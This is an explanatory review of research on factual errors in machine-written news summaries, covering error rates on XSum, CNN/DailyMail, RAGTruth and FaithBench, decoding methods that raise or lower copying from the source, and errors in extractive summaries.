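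Names that appear in the article, exactly or as a variant, were correct in 90% of cases. Of the names that do not appear there in any form, annotators could infer 29% from the article and classed the other 71% as hallucinations. Some of the inferable names were also used wrongly, so about 75% of names absent from the article were wrong, compared with 10% of names that appear in it.

But by an automatic count, only 0.5% of the names and quantities in BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries are absent from the article when it uses ordinary beam search. Out of 1,000 names and quantities, five would be absent, and about four of those would be wrong. About 100 of the other 995 would also be wrong if the 10% rate held. A checker who looked only at the absent ones would then catch about four of roughly 104 errors.

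The 10% probably overstates the errors in ordinary output, because most of the 77 summaries came from random sampling, which picks unlikely words more often than beam search does. Even at a rate of 1%, misused names from the article would outnumber wrong names that are absent from it by more than two to one. The check has much more to find on XSum, where 28% of the names and quantities in BART's summaries are absent from the article.

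### How often LLMs make errors in summaries

The largest set of human judgments on LLM news summaries is RAGTruth, the collection used in the tests of uncertainty scores. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 943 news articles to six LLMs released in 2023, and two annotators marked the unsupported passages in each summary. GPT-3.5 made errors in 6% of its summaries and GPT-4 in 8%. Llama 2's error rate fell with model size, from 46% to 31% to 22%, and Mistral 7B had the highest rate, 65%.

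Summaries more often added information with no basis in the source than contradicted it. Additions counted as errors even when they were true, such as the name of a local official whom the article doesn't mention. Longer articles led to more errors, with 0.44 per summary for the longest third of articles and 0.29 for the shortest third. Errors tended to occur towards the end of a summary.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects hard cases, passages for which automatic error detectors disagreed about the LLMs' summaries. Some of the passages were designed to mislead a model. Annotators separated unwanted errors from disputed cases and from harmless additions that a reader would accept. GPT-4o made an unwanted error in 39% of its summaries and Command-R, the worst of the ten LLMs, in 74%. These rates apply only to hard cases, and they depend heavily on what is counted. Claude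 3.5 Sonnet's rate is 49% for unwanted errors alone and 84% when disputed cases and harmless additions are included.

The annotators in that study had a tool that highlighted source sentences similar in meaning to a selected phrase. Bao and colleagues built it because they found that modern LLMs reword too much for exact string matching to help much in finding the evidence.

Newer error rates often come from an LLM judge. For *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), Huang, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o label more than 100,000 summaries by four small open LLMs. On CNN/DailyMail articles, GPT-4o flagged unsupported text in 64% of the summaries by the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and in 17% of those by Llama 3.1 with eight billion. Within the flagged summaries, it labeled 8% to 14% of the text as unsupported.

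GPT-4o is an unreliable judge of difficult cases, however. On FaithBench, Bao and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) at 56%, where guessing gives 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 79.5% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for o3-mini when they are prompted with a method called FaithJudge on the final, 750-summary version of FaithBench.

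Liu and colleagues report ratings for the strongest models of early 2026, but not the share of summaries with errors. Crowd workers scored summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of all five models on informativeness and faithfulness. They also scored higher on four automatic fact-checkers that compare each claim with outside sources. When Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the source, the human summaries scored below the models' average on one of the five collections, popular science. The instructions for that collection invited writers to explain technical terms, which may require information that is not in the source.

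The human summaries in that study were more faithful and also had a more varied vocabulary, so their writers probably reworded more. This agrees with the results for XSum journalists. Skilled people can use a lot of new wording without making more errors, so any link between new wording and errors in a model's output must come partly from the model.

### Do the marked errors fall in the new wording?

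RAGTruth and FaithBench include sources, LLM summaries and the exact location of each error, which is enough to test the bigram rule directly. A program could label every word pair in the summaries as existing or novel and count the errors in each group. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues made this comparison.

Huang and Lane (2026) did not make this comparison either, although their *SHAM-Bench* combined nine sets of span-marked responses to test detectors. The seven detectors range from small fine-tuned classifiers to a prompted GPT-5-mini, and none is a simple overlap rule. Huang and Lane scored them by F1, which combines the share of a detector's flagged words that are unsupported with the share of unsupported words that it flags. The best F1 for locating errors in summaries was 0.54 out of 1, so finding the exact words remains difficult even for trained detectors.

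Their word counts put limits on how well an overlap rule could do:

| Summaries | Average length in words | Unsupported words |
|---|---|---|
| XSum systems of 2020 | 20.5 | 47% |
| FaithBench | 101 | 15% |
| RAGTruth | 124 | 3% |

The first row uses the four models' summaries from Maynez and colleagues' study, with annotations adapted to mark individual words. Durmus and colleagues found that, for similar models, only 29% to 34% of the single words in XSum summaries are absent from the article. Even if all those new words were unsupported, at least a quarter of the unsupported words would still occur in the article. Some of them will be small words such as "the" inside a marked phrase.

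Between 74% and 81% of the word pairs in these summaries are novel. If a checker flagged the second word of each novel pair, at most about 60% of its flags could be correct. That is at best a modest improvement on flagging every word in the summary, which would be correct 47% of the time.

The limit is tighter for LLMs because their errors are rarer. Wang and colleagues measured a coverage of 0.83 in LLM summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, so about 17% of the words were new. If 3% of words are unsupported, as in RAGTruth, fewer than one new word in five could be an error, even if every error were in a new word. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different LLMs. Still, the limit is comparable to the precision of GPT-4 Turbo as a detector. When Niu and colleagues asked it to mark the unsupported text in RAGTruth summaries, only 15% of what it marked was unsupported,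 though it found 65% of the unsupported text. These limits don't show how many errors a search of the new words would find.

The closest published test uses RAGTruth's question answering, not its summaries. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) computed coverage and density for six LLMs' answers to 839 questions and compared them with the frequency of marked errors. LLMs that copied more made fewer errors. But this result comes from only six models, which differ in much more than copying. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made about 0.1 errors per 100 words, while the four open models made 0.4 to 0.6, so any other trait that separates the two groups would correlate with errors just as well. The comparison is also between whole models, so it doesn't show whether errors fall in the words that an LLM didn't copy.

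Katwe and colleagues' abstraction ratio flagged 22 of 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by the PEGASUS model trained on XSum. They describe this as a correct identification, although they did not check the ratio against human judgments.

### Why XSum and CNN/DailyMail are a misleading comparison

The strongest evidence that new wording leads to errors is the gap between the two datasets, but they differ in two ways. XSum's references reword more and contain more unsupported content, and a model trained to imitate them can learn to do both. Goyal and Durrett give these flawed references as one reason why models trained on XSum invent content.

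In the annotations by Maynez and colleagues, 63% to 72% of the models' XSum summaries contained extrinsic content, as did 73% of the journalists' reference summaries. The similar rates suggest that the models learned this behavior from the references. Imitation is a less likely explanation for intrinsic errors, which the models made more than twice as often as the journalists.

LLMs offer another way to separate the effects, because they can summarize XSum articles without fine-tuning on XSum references. In the summaries that GPT-4o labelled, the larger Llama made errors on 25% of XSum articles and 17% of CNN/DailyMail articles. For the smallest model, the rates were 70% and 64%. The gap was widest for OLMo 2 (39% and 22%) and almost absent for SmolLM2 (56% and 55%). XSum articles are therefore somewhat harder to summarize accurately, perhaps because the opening sentence is missing, but most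 of these gaps are much smaller than the 30 points or more that Durmus and colleagues found for models trained on the two datasets. This supports the idea that XSum's references contribute to errors, but it doesn't show how much, because the LLMs also differ from those older models in size and pretraining, and GPT-4o's labels are less reliable than human ones.

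## What happens to accuracy when a model is made to copy more or less?

Comparisons between different models mix the effect of copying with differences in training data and design. Researchers can largely separate them by taking one trained model and changing only how it picks words, so that it copies more or less from the same articles.

### Forcing a pointer-generator to use its vocabulary

Wilber and colleagues did this with the pointer-generator by raising p_gen, its weight on the vocabulary, at every step to

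p_min + (1 − p_min) × p_gen

where p_min is a floor that the experimenter chooses. With p_min at 0 the network works as usual, and with p_min at 1 it cannot copy at all. A p_gen of 0.20, about the average for the network trained on CNN/DailyMail, becomes 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 when p_min is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

One of the test articles is about the footballer Raheem Sterling, who is 20, is not ready to sign a new contract with Liverpool and has managed six goals that season. The summary changed as follows:

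| p_min | Content of the summary |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sterling is not ready to sign a new contract. He has managed six goals, one fewer than Jon Walters. |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | The same, but the last sentence repeats the one before it and drops Walters. |
| 0.75 | "Contract" becomes "deal" and "managed" becomes "scored". The 20-year-old has six Premier League goals and, in the next sentence, three goals. |
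| 1 | Manchester United play Manchester City on Saturday. A striker has four league goals, a 19-year-old has three, and readers should click for more news. |

With the generation probability set to 0.5 or lower, the summary barely changed, probably because the vocabulary distribution also gave a high probability to the next word of the article. At 0.75, the network used synonyms and got the number of goals wrong. At 1, it invented a match, changed the player's age and left out Sterling. The invitation to click probably comes from the training data, since the journalist's summary of this article ends with a similar line.

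Wilber and colleagues conclude that the network can shorten sentences and replace words, but lacks the understanding of meaning needed to paraphrase faithfully. They base this on a few randomly sampled articles and give no count of errors. They did not try the method on the XSum network, which already copies rarely.

The test also puts the network at a disadvantage. Training rewards the mixed probability of the next word, so where copying already predicts that word well, there is little pressure on the vocabulary distribution to predict it too. Forced generation then relies on the vocabulary distribution at those steps.

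### A penalty that grows with the length of the copy

Dreyer and colleagues designed a constraint that works on models without a switch, and tested it on BART. During decoding, they multiply the probability of a candidate summary by a discount for each fragment it shares with the source. For a fragment of |f| words, the discount is

λ = 2^(−|f|²/h²)

The setting h is the length at which a copied fragment halves the probability, so a smaller h discourages copying more strongly. With h = 4, one eight-word fragment multiplies the probability by 2^(−4) = 0.0625, while two separate four-word fragments multiply it by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Because the fragment length is squared, one long quotation lowers the probability more than the same number of words copied in scattered pieces, which a reader is less likely to recognize as copied.

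The decoder applies the discount word by word. With h = 4, it multiplies the probability of the fourth copied word in a row by 0.74 and that of the eighth by 0.52. Suppose, with invented figures, that BART gives the article's next word a probability of 0.60 and a different word 0.35. At the fourth word, the discount reduces 0.60 to 0.44, so the copied word still scores higher. At the eighth, the discount reduces it to 0.31, so the different word scores higher.

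Dividing by the discount instead of multiplying turns the penalty into a reward for copying. With h = 2, this makes a four-word fragment 16 times more probable.

In one example, a newspaper reports that a panda cub at the National Zoo made his debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. Two summaries with MINT (abstractiveness) scores of 46% and 67% are correct. A third, with a score of 80%, wrongly states that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the birth took five minutes.

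### 10,200 judgments

Dreyer and colleagues used four BART models, one trained on CNN/DailyMail, one on XSum and two on Multi-News, a collection in which an editor's summary covers several articles about the same event. They generated summaries of the test articles under 17 combinations of model and constraint, and collected human judgments of 600 summaries from each combination.

Three crowd workers judged one randomly chosen sentence per summary against the nine most similar article sentences. The workers had passed a screening test with a pass rate of about 15%. As a check, workers also judged seven sets of 150 summaries that professional news editors had already judged in full. The workers' and editors' rates for the seven sets correlated at 0.88. For XSum, the workers also saw the article's opening sentence, which the model had not received, so a detail the model added counted as supported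 if it happened to match that sentence.

| Constraint | CNN/DailyMail: MINT | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | XSum: MINT | XSum: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying, h = 1 | – | – | 55.8% | 53.7% |
| Reward for copying, h = 2 | 9.7% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 51.7% |
| None | 17.6% | 91.2% | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| Penalty, h = 4 | 43.5% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
| Penalty, h = 2 | 70.8% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 40.7% |

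All four models became less accurate each time they were made to use more new wording, but at different rates. Based on a straight line fitted to each model's results, accuracy fell by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in MINT on CNN/DailyMail, about 4 on XSum and more than 5 on Multi-News.

The mild penalty gave a good trade-off on CNN/DailyMail. It more than doubled the MINT score and cut the share of four-word sequences copied from the article from 72% to 35%, while ROUGE stayed about the same. Raters found the reworded summaries more informative than the unconstrained ones in 47% of cases and less informative in 37%. But the share of unfaithful sentences rose from 8.8% to 13.0%, and it reached 23.3% under the strong penalty. On XSum, where BART already rewords heavily, most raters saw no difference and the rest slightly preferred the unconstrained version.

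### Rewording, or writing against the model's preference?

Within each column of the table, the trained model and the articles stay the same, so the constraint caused the change in accuracy. But a penalty on copying makes BART reword and also makes it write something other than the text it gives the highest probability.

Choosing less probable text can by itself make summaries less accurate. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compares ways of choosing words by AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency with the source. BART's XSum summaries scored 61.9 with beam search, 58.9 when the decoder always took the most probable next word, and 19.2 when it drew words at random according to their probabilities. For a Llama model, the scores were 86.1, 83.6 and 67.3. Random sampling is a much cruder change than the penalty,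 under which the decoder still searches for a probable text, but it does not specifically target copying.

If this were the whole explanation, a reward for copying should also have lowered accuracy, because it too moves BART away from the text it would otherwise generate. But accuracy rose by 3.6 points on CNN/DailyMail and by up to 8.4 points on XSum. Copying itself therefore improves accuracy to some extent. However, the reward lowered the ROUGE score for the longest common subsequence on the full test sets, from 41.0 to 37.9 on CNN/DailyMail and, with the strongest reward, from 36.8 to 30.8 on XSum.

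The losses under the penalty are harder to interpret. The penalty applies to every fragment shared with the article, including names and set phrases that have no accurate substitute. With h = 2, keeping a four-word name divides the probability by 16. A person rewording the article would keep the name, but a penalized model may replace it with a wrong one. The results may therefore overstate how many errors a model would make if it had learned to reword well. The workers judged whole sentences, so it is also unclear whether the errors were in the new words.

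### Equal copying, unequal accuracy

The constraint also makes it possible to compare models at the same level of copying. Without it, the CNN/DailyMail model copies most of its text and the XSum model very little, so their difference in accuracy could come from copying alone. Dreyer and colleagues used each model's trend line to estimate its accuracy at a MINT score of 50%, and got 84.4% for the CNN/DailyMail model and 56.7% for the XSum model.

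Without constraints, the two models are 46 points apart in faithfulness. At equal abstractiveness they are still 28 points apart, so the difference in copying accounts for roughly 40% of the gap. The XSum figure at equal abstractiveness lies slightly outside the measured range, since even the strongest reward lowered that model's MINT score only to 55.8%. But the measured results also show a large gap at similar abstractiveness. The CNN/DailyMail model was faithful in 76.7% of sentences at a MINT score of 70.8%, and the XSum model was faithful in 51.7% at a score of 74.5%.

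The rest of the gap could come from the training summaries or from the articles, because each model summarized articles from its own collection. The two Multi-News models give a closer comparison. They differ in how much of the articles BART received. At a MINT score of 50%, accuracy was 68.9% with 800 words of input and 64.4% with 500. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the difference to reference summaries that mention things missing from the shorter input.

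Accuracy also varies between models that share the same training data and copy about equally. In a second set of 4,200 judgments, the researchers compared five models, all of which they tested on CNN/DailyMail:

| CNN/DailyMail | MINT | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 5.5% | 92.5% |
| BERTSUM | 14.1% | 90.0% |
| BART | 16.8% | 91.2% |
| BottomUp | 17.2% | 67.3% |
| FastRL | 18.9% | 81.5% |

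BART and BottomUp have almost the same MINT score, but BottomUp's sentences were unfaithful nearly four times as often. BART also rewords more than the pointer-generator but is almost as accurate. As in the ratings by Durmus and colleagues, a model that rewords more is not always less accurate.

### One score for both qualities

Dreyer and colleagues argue that accuracy rates mean little without the amount of rewording, just as a search engine's precision means little without its recall. They propose an adjusted score:

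(2 × accuracy + MINT) ÷ 3

Without a constraint, BART scores (2 × 91.2 + 17.6)/3 = 66.7 on CNN/DailyMail. The pointer-generator is the most accurate of the five models but scores only 63.5 because it copies so much.

The factor of 2 reflects the view that accuracy matters more, but the paper acknowledges that no weight is correct in advance. With this weight, a model that loses one point of accuracy has to gain two points of MINT to make up for it. On CNN/DailyMail, the penalties raise MINT by more than two points for each point of accuracy lost, so the strongest penalty gets the best score, 74.7, with almost one sentence in four unfaithful. With a factor of 4, the same setting comes last, scoring 75.5 against 78.3 for the mild penalty. Under the original weight, an error-free summary copied entirely from the article would score 66.7, the same as BART's ordinary output.

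The score therefore depends on a judgment about how much rewording is worth to a reader. For a medical or legal summary, hardly any gain in style would justify one unfaithful sentence in four. Plotting the two numbers separately avoids having to make that judgment.

### Rewarding word pairs from the source

The penalties and rewards above were tried on BART, a fine-tuned summarizer. BLooP, the method of Iyer and Caragea, applies a reward for copying to LLMs that write summaries on request. Before decoding, a program lists every pair of adjacent tokens within a sentence of the source. At each step it looks up the token the LLM has just written and adds a constant, α, to the score of every token that follows it somewhere in the source:

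new score = old score + α, if the last token and the candidate form a pair from the source

An LLM turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so adding α to a token's score multiplies its odds by e^α. Iyer and Caragea chose α using about 1,100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Their values were 3 for Llama 3.1, 4 for Mistral Nemo and 6 for Gemma 2, which multiply the odds by about 20, 55 and 400. Every candidate in the list gets the same bonus, so their relative order does not change. The program withholds the bonus when the LLM is about to end the summary, because the bonus would otherwise make the LLM keep writing.

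The article about the world's oldest person contains "has died a few weeks after", so once an LLM has written "died", BLooP favours "a". If, to use invented figures again, the LLM gave "on" a probability of 0.50 and "a" 0.05, a bonus of 3 would put "a" ahead, and the LLM would not start writing the false "died on March 5, 1898". But if the LLM wrote "on" anyway, BLooP would favour "March", because the article also contains "Born on March 5".

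The bonus changed between 7% and 15% of the next-token choices, depending on the LLM and the dataset. Most automatic scores improved, but they compare a summary with its reference, and CNN/DailyMail references reuse the article's wording. The direct evidence on faithfulness comes from raters who compared summaries that Llama 3.1 wrote with and without BLooP for 50 news articles. The BLooP version was more faithful for 18% of the articles and less faithful for 8%, and the other 74% were ties. Informativeness was almost even, at 48% to 52%, and every readability comparison was a tie.

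Iyer and Caragea call the gain in faithfulness significant, but it comes from one version being more faithful on nine articles and the other on four. If the two versions were equally faithful, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

The loss of new wording is clearer. Llama's CNN/DailyMail summaries contained 3.5% of the journalists' new word pairs without BLooP and 1.5% with it. The new pairs that remained were slightly more likely to match the journalists' (3.6% with BLooP against 3.2% without). Iyer and Caragea take this as a sign of selective copying, though all of these percentages are small.

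They print summaries of one article from each dataset as examples in which BLooP improved every automatic score, but even these contain faults. One article reports that Dejphon Chansiri, chairman of the football club Sheffield Wednesday, said a trio would form a "three-man sporting director by committee". Gemma with BLooP attributes the remark to Paul Aldridge, the departing chief executive. Every word pair in the false sentence occurs in the article, which has "Aldridge said" before another quotation and "said the trio" after Chansiri's name, so BLooP rewarded the wrong attribution like any other copy. Without BLooP, Gemma made a different mistake, apparently counting Aldridge as a member of the committee.

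In the Multi-News example, about a customer who died after eating a sandwich from the chain Pret a Manger, Gemma with BLooP reports the death twice. It also repeats a supplier's denial almost word for word.

### A pointer inside an LLM

*LargePiG* (Sun, Si and colleagues, 2024) mixes copying and generating as the pointer-generator does, but without training a switch between them. Its copy distribution is the LLM's own attention to the source, averaged over heads and rescaled to add up to 1. The more the last layer's next-word prediction differs from the predictions read from the layers just below it, the more weight LargePiG gives to copying. Predictions for words such as "of" settle early, while those for names, places and dates keep changing up to the last layers.

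LargePiG copies most where the LLM is about to write a fact, while BLooP adds the same bonus for copying at every step. BLooP takes the preceding word into account, and LargePiG uses attention to find the right place in the source. Iyer and Caragea object that LargePiG needs attention weights, which fast software for running LLMs doesn't store. LargePiG took only 3% to 6% longer than ordinary decoding, but on software that provides the weights.

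The tests of LargePiG concern search queries for documents and videos, not summaries. With a plain prompt, LargePiG raised by about 1 to 3.5 points the share of cases in which the LLM gave the best query a higher probability than any bad one. In a test of choosing the true continuation of a passage, it raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 58.3 to 71.0 on news but only from 58.6 to 60.4 on Wikipedia, where the model already knew many of the facts. Copying seems to help most when the source contains information the model lacks, as news articles usually do. No published study compares LargePiG with BLooP on news summarization.

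### How far a bonus can go

A simpler method raises the score of every token that occurs in the source, whatever word came before it. Iyer and Caragea rejected this method for BLooP, but Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built three versions of it in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*. The first adds a fixed bonus, and the second makes the bonus larger the more the source changes the LLM's prediction. The third also gives more of the bonus to source tokens that receive attention and resemble the rest of the source in meaning.

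On XSum, the first two versions scored 54 to 67 on an automatic factuality measure, compared with 10 to 52 for three rival decoding methods. The results tables do not include ordinary decoding, so they do not show how much the bonus improves on it. Three annotators rated the faithfulness of a mixture of news summaries and answers to questions, and gave the third version 4.31 out of 5, compared with 4.03 and 3.82 for two of the rivals.

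Boosting failed in some of the same experiments. An overly large bonus made CNN/DailyMail summaries worse. When the researchers removed the part of the third version that measures similarity in meaning, ROUGE collapsed from 35.8 to 4.5, so a bonus given to the wrong words can ruin the text. On questions whose supplied passage contradicts what the LLM learned in training, the LLM answered correctly 26% to 36% of the time with the fixed bonus, compared with 74% to 87% with a rival method that lowers the probability of whatever the LLM would predict without the passage. Making source words more likely is evidently a weak remedy when the LLM's training strongly favors a different answer.

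An LLM that has started to copy a passage may still make mistakes. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked LLMs to reproduce exact passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. The LLMs sometimes replaced a word in the middle of a passage and sometimes continued past its end. They usually scored correctly copied tokens well above the alternatives, and the errors occurred where that gap was narrow.

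The proposed remedy is a small add-on that decides when to start copying and how long a passage to try, then checks that passage token by token and keeps only the part that passes. It raised the share of exact copies by 35% compared with ordinary decoding. This is useful when a summary has to quote a contract clause, but the test did not measure whether the rest of the summary was accurate.

### Steering by meaning instead of wording

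A decoder can also check whether the source supports a sentence, regardless of shared words. *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes a small, one-billion-parameter model that reads the source and an unfinished summary and estimates the probability p that the source supports the text so far. The decoder runs this model for each plausible next token. If p is below 0.5, the decoder lowers the token's score by adding λ × ln(p/(1 − p)), which becomes more negative as p falls. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other tokens keep their scores. In principle, this check can penalize "on" after "died", or the wrong speaker before "said", where a count of word pairs detects little or nothing wrong.

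When an 8-billion-parameter Llama summarized XSum articles, an automatic checker judged 81.5% of its sentences to be supported with ordinary decoding and 87.0% with the method. On CNN/DailyMail the share rose from 87.9% to 90.8%. The gain on XSum was larger for a one-billion-parameter Llama, from 66.7% to 74.8%, with fluency about the same. With the method, the larger model took 1.4 times as long to write a summary. Both the method and the evaluation rely on models trained to detect unsupported text, so neither would catch errors that such models tend to miss.

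An older method drafts the rest of the summary for each candidate word and scores the complete text. It was about 25 times slower in the same comparison and reached 70.9% with the small Llama. The method comes from *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), which also measures abstractiveness with MINT scores. On CNN/DailyMail, steering towards faithfulness made summaries less abstractive, but faithfulness rose by much more than abstractiveness fell. When the decoder's score also rewarded abstractiveness, one version improved slightly on both.

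## Can copied text be wrong and new wording be right?

Making a model copy more reduces errors on average, but copied text can still mislead and new wording can be accurate. A passage can be copied or newly worded, and the source may or may not support it, which gives four combinations. These examples come from computer-written summaries of CNN and BBC articles.

| | The article supports it | The article does not support it |
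|---|---|---|
| Copied | "The ship, the Mu Du Bong, was detained after it ran aground" | "They will soon be sent back to North Korea", where "they" has come to include a ship as well as its crew |
| New wording | A politician set out his plans "in a speech to MEPs", where the article has "told the European Parliament" | A siege in Sydney took place at "the Waverley cafe", a name that does not come from the article |

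Both copied sentences are from one summary of an article about a North Korean cargo ship that Mexico was holding. In the article, "They will soon be sent back" comes after a passage about the 33 crew members, who were staying at a hotel. The summary leaves out that passage and includes an earlier sentence in which North Korea demands the release of "the vessel and crew", so a reader will take "they" to mean both. Comparing the wording can't detect this error because every word pair in the misleading sentence occurs in the article, whereas the false sentence about the world's oldest person, who "died on March 5", has one new word pair where its two fragments meet.

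### Errors in purely extractive summaries

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often copied text misleads. They collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from each of 16 extractive systems, 1,600 in total. Four annotators with a background in language processing labelled them over about three months. Two annotators labelled each summary independently and then settled their differences, except in the most subjective category, misleading information, where an error counted only if both saw one.

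| Type of error | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A pronoun or a phrase such as "the man" refers to something else than it does in the article | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or a clause attaches to the wrong statement | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or a clause lacks the statement it depends on | 10.7% |
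| Other misleading information | The selection of sentences gives a false impression | 4.9% |

Summaries of one article about Mount Everest contained several of these errors. According to the article, most climbers fail to reach the summit but leave their trash behind, and "that's why" a group from the Indian army plans to climb the mountain and collect it. One system kept the sentences about the failed climbers and the army group but dropped the one about trash, so "that's why" seems to refer to the climbers' failure. Another system, which selects clauses instead of whole sentences, placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit.

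Cutting a clause can also make a summary present a reported mistake as fact. An article about newborn quintuplets in Houston mentions early news reports that the girls were the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States, then corrects them with a case from 1959. A system that selects clauses kept only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". Zhang and colleagues point out that the summary has lost "born in the U.S.". It also omits the correction and the attribution to early reports.

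Summaries in the last category can mislead without a faulty pronoun or linking word. In a steak-eating contest in Texas, teams of football players and wrestlers competed against a 124-pound woman, who won by eating more than 13 pounds of steak. One summary consists of the sentence introducing the teams, a sentence stating that the contest "wasn't even close", and the sentence about the 13 pounds. Because it leaves out the woman, it suggests that the football players and wrestlers won.

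Under a broad definition of error, 30.3% of the summaries had at least one of the five problems. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse make a summary inconsistent with its article in the strict sense, and together they affect about 5% of the summaries at most. A reader may still interpret an incomplete reference correctly. In one summary, "its website" could belong to the energy company PG&E or to the commission that fined it, but the customer numbers in the same sentence suggest the company.

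Zhang and colleagues compare their 30.3% with two earlier studies of abstractive summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. One found that the source did not support about 30% of the summaries, and the other found errors in about 42%, including problems with coreference, discourse and grammar. The first study's 30% is more comparable with the strict figure of 5% than with 30.3%, so purely extractive systems were still much more accurate.

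The error rate also varied with where the sentences came from. Taking the first three sentences of each article produced the fewest types of error, an average of 0.05 per summary, because an opening passage usually makes sense by itself. The two systems that choose text to overlap as much as possible with the human-written reference had the highest averages, 0.63 when selecting sentences and 1.04 when selecting clauses. They often take text from the middle of an article, away from the names and statements it depends on. A high ROUGE score is therefore not evidence that an extractive summary is reliable.

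These errors arise between sentences, so judging sentences one at a time will miss most of them. This affects the earlier estimates for the pointer-generator, whose sentences are often exact copies. Durmus and colleagues set such sentences aside as very likely to be faithful, which is reasonable for each sentence alone but not for a whole summary. Huang and colleagues found no misstated or invented facts in the output of four extractive systems, but they were counting a different kind of error.

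Abstractive models make similar mistakes within a single sentence when they join fragments. In Durmus and colleagues' sample, one article reports that the footballers Ross Wallace and Steven Reid could return for a match, but the summary names "Dean Marney and Steven Reid". Copying a single name can also cause an error. A BBC article describes a man from Swansea who died when a power station collapsed. BART's summary calls the building "Swansea Bay Power Station", although Swansea was only the man's home.

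### Supported paraphrase and inference

Whether new wording is supported depends on how much freedom a summarizer has. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) sets out rules for annotators that allow a good deal. A sentence counts as consistent with the source if it

- uses other expressions with the same meaning,
- leaves out details,
- replaces a specific term with a broader one, or the reverse,
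- combines information from different parts of the text, or
- draws a conclusion that the source clearly supports.

Under these rules, "in a speech to MEPs" is an acceptable paraphrase of "told the European Parliament", although the two share almost no words. An inference is harder to judge because it often needs knowledge from outside the text. When BART replaced "the prime minister" with "David Cameron", a strict annotator could call the name an addition, and a lenient one could call it an inference that any British reader would make.

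### True additions

Some new content is true although nothing in the source supports it. The summary with the speech to MEPs describes the speaker as "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", while the article has only "Mr Juncker". Another summary mentions a pet chameleon in "a Cardiff park". The article names the park, which is in Cardiff, but doesn't name the city.

To count such additions, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, labelled all 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. They used Wikipedia and web searches to check those that the article did not support.

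| Status | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Not supported, but true | 15.5% |
| Not supported, and false or impossible to confirm | 14.8% |
| In the article, but misused | 1.9% |

Slightly more than half of the unsupported items were true, whereas more than 90% of the models' extrinsic content was false in the study by Maynez and colleagues. The figures are not directly comparable, because that study tested older models and had annotators mark whole phrases. Its figure therefore includes errors such as invented events, which a count of names and numbers leaves out.

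Cao and colleagues then tried to tell true additions from false ones automatically. Their method compares two probabilities for each item e in a summary:

prior = P(e | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(e | rest of the summary, article)

To compute the prior, they hide the item and use BART to estimate, without the article, how likely the item is to fill the gap. For the posterior, they use a version of BART that they trained to fill such gaps with the article available. If a name has several tokens, they multiply the tokens' probabilities. They reason that the article gives no extra evidence for a false name, so its probability should stay low.

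Both models use the words on either side of the gap, while an ordinary summarizer uses only the words before it. An ordinary summarizer may give a correct name a low probability just because the summary could have mentioned something else there. Fixing the rest of the sentence removes most of that uncertainty.

The average posterior was 0.76 for supported items, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. A simple classifier then labelled each new item from the 20 most similar labelled items, based on the prior, the posterior and whether the item occurs in the article. Comparing the two probabilities mattered less than the method's design suggests. Leaving out the prior lowered the classifier's score for separating true from false items only from 81.8 to 80.1, but leaving out the posterior lowered it to 70.3.

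Cao and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which treats any item that is missing from the article as unsupported and false. It was 92.9% accurate at identifying unsupported items, compared with 93.1% for the classifier. For names and numbers in XSum summaries, checking whether an item appears in the article is therefore a good test of whether the article supports it. However, the researchers had removed the few misused items, such as "Swansea", which the rule cannot catch. The rule also can't separate true additions from false ones, because it treats them all as false. It was 81.3% accurate at judging whether items were true, compared with 91.0% for the classifier. Calling every item true would have been about 85% accurate, because false items are rare.

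Even the classifier missed 44% of the false additions. It also checks only names, dates, numbers and similar details. For example, the summary with the invented "Waverley cafe" adds that two women died in the siege, which happened at the Lindt Café. One of the two victims, Tori Johnson, was a man, but the method would not check "women" because it is neither a name nor a number.

### Are true additions errors?

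Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary, partly because people often write for a particular audience and a good summary reflects an understanding of the subject as well as the text. Cao and colleagues add that most earlier work tried to remove every unsupported statement. That approach would remove Juncker's correct title as well as an invented café, even though the title helps readers who don't know who he is.

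Other researchers count any unsupported addition as unfaithful, whether or not it is true. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) apply this strict rule in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, as did the annotators of RAGTruth.

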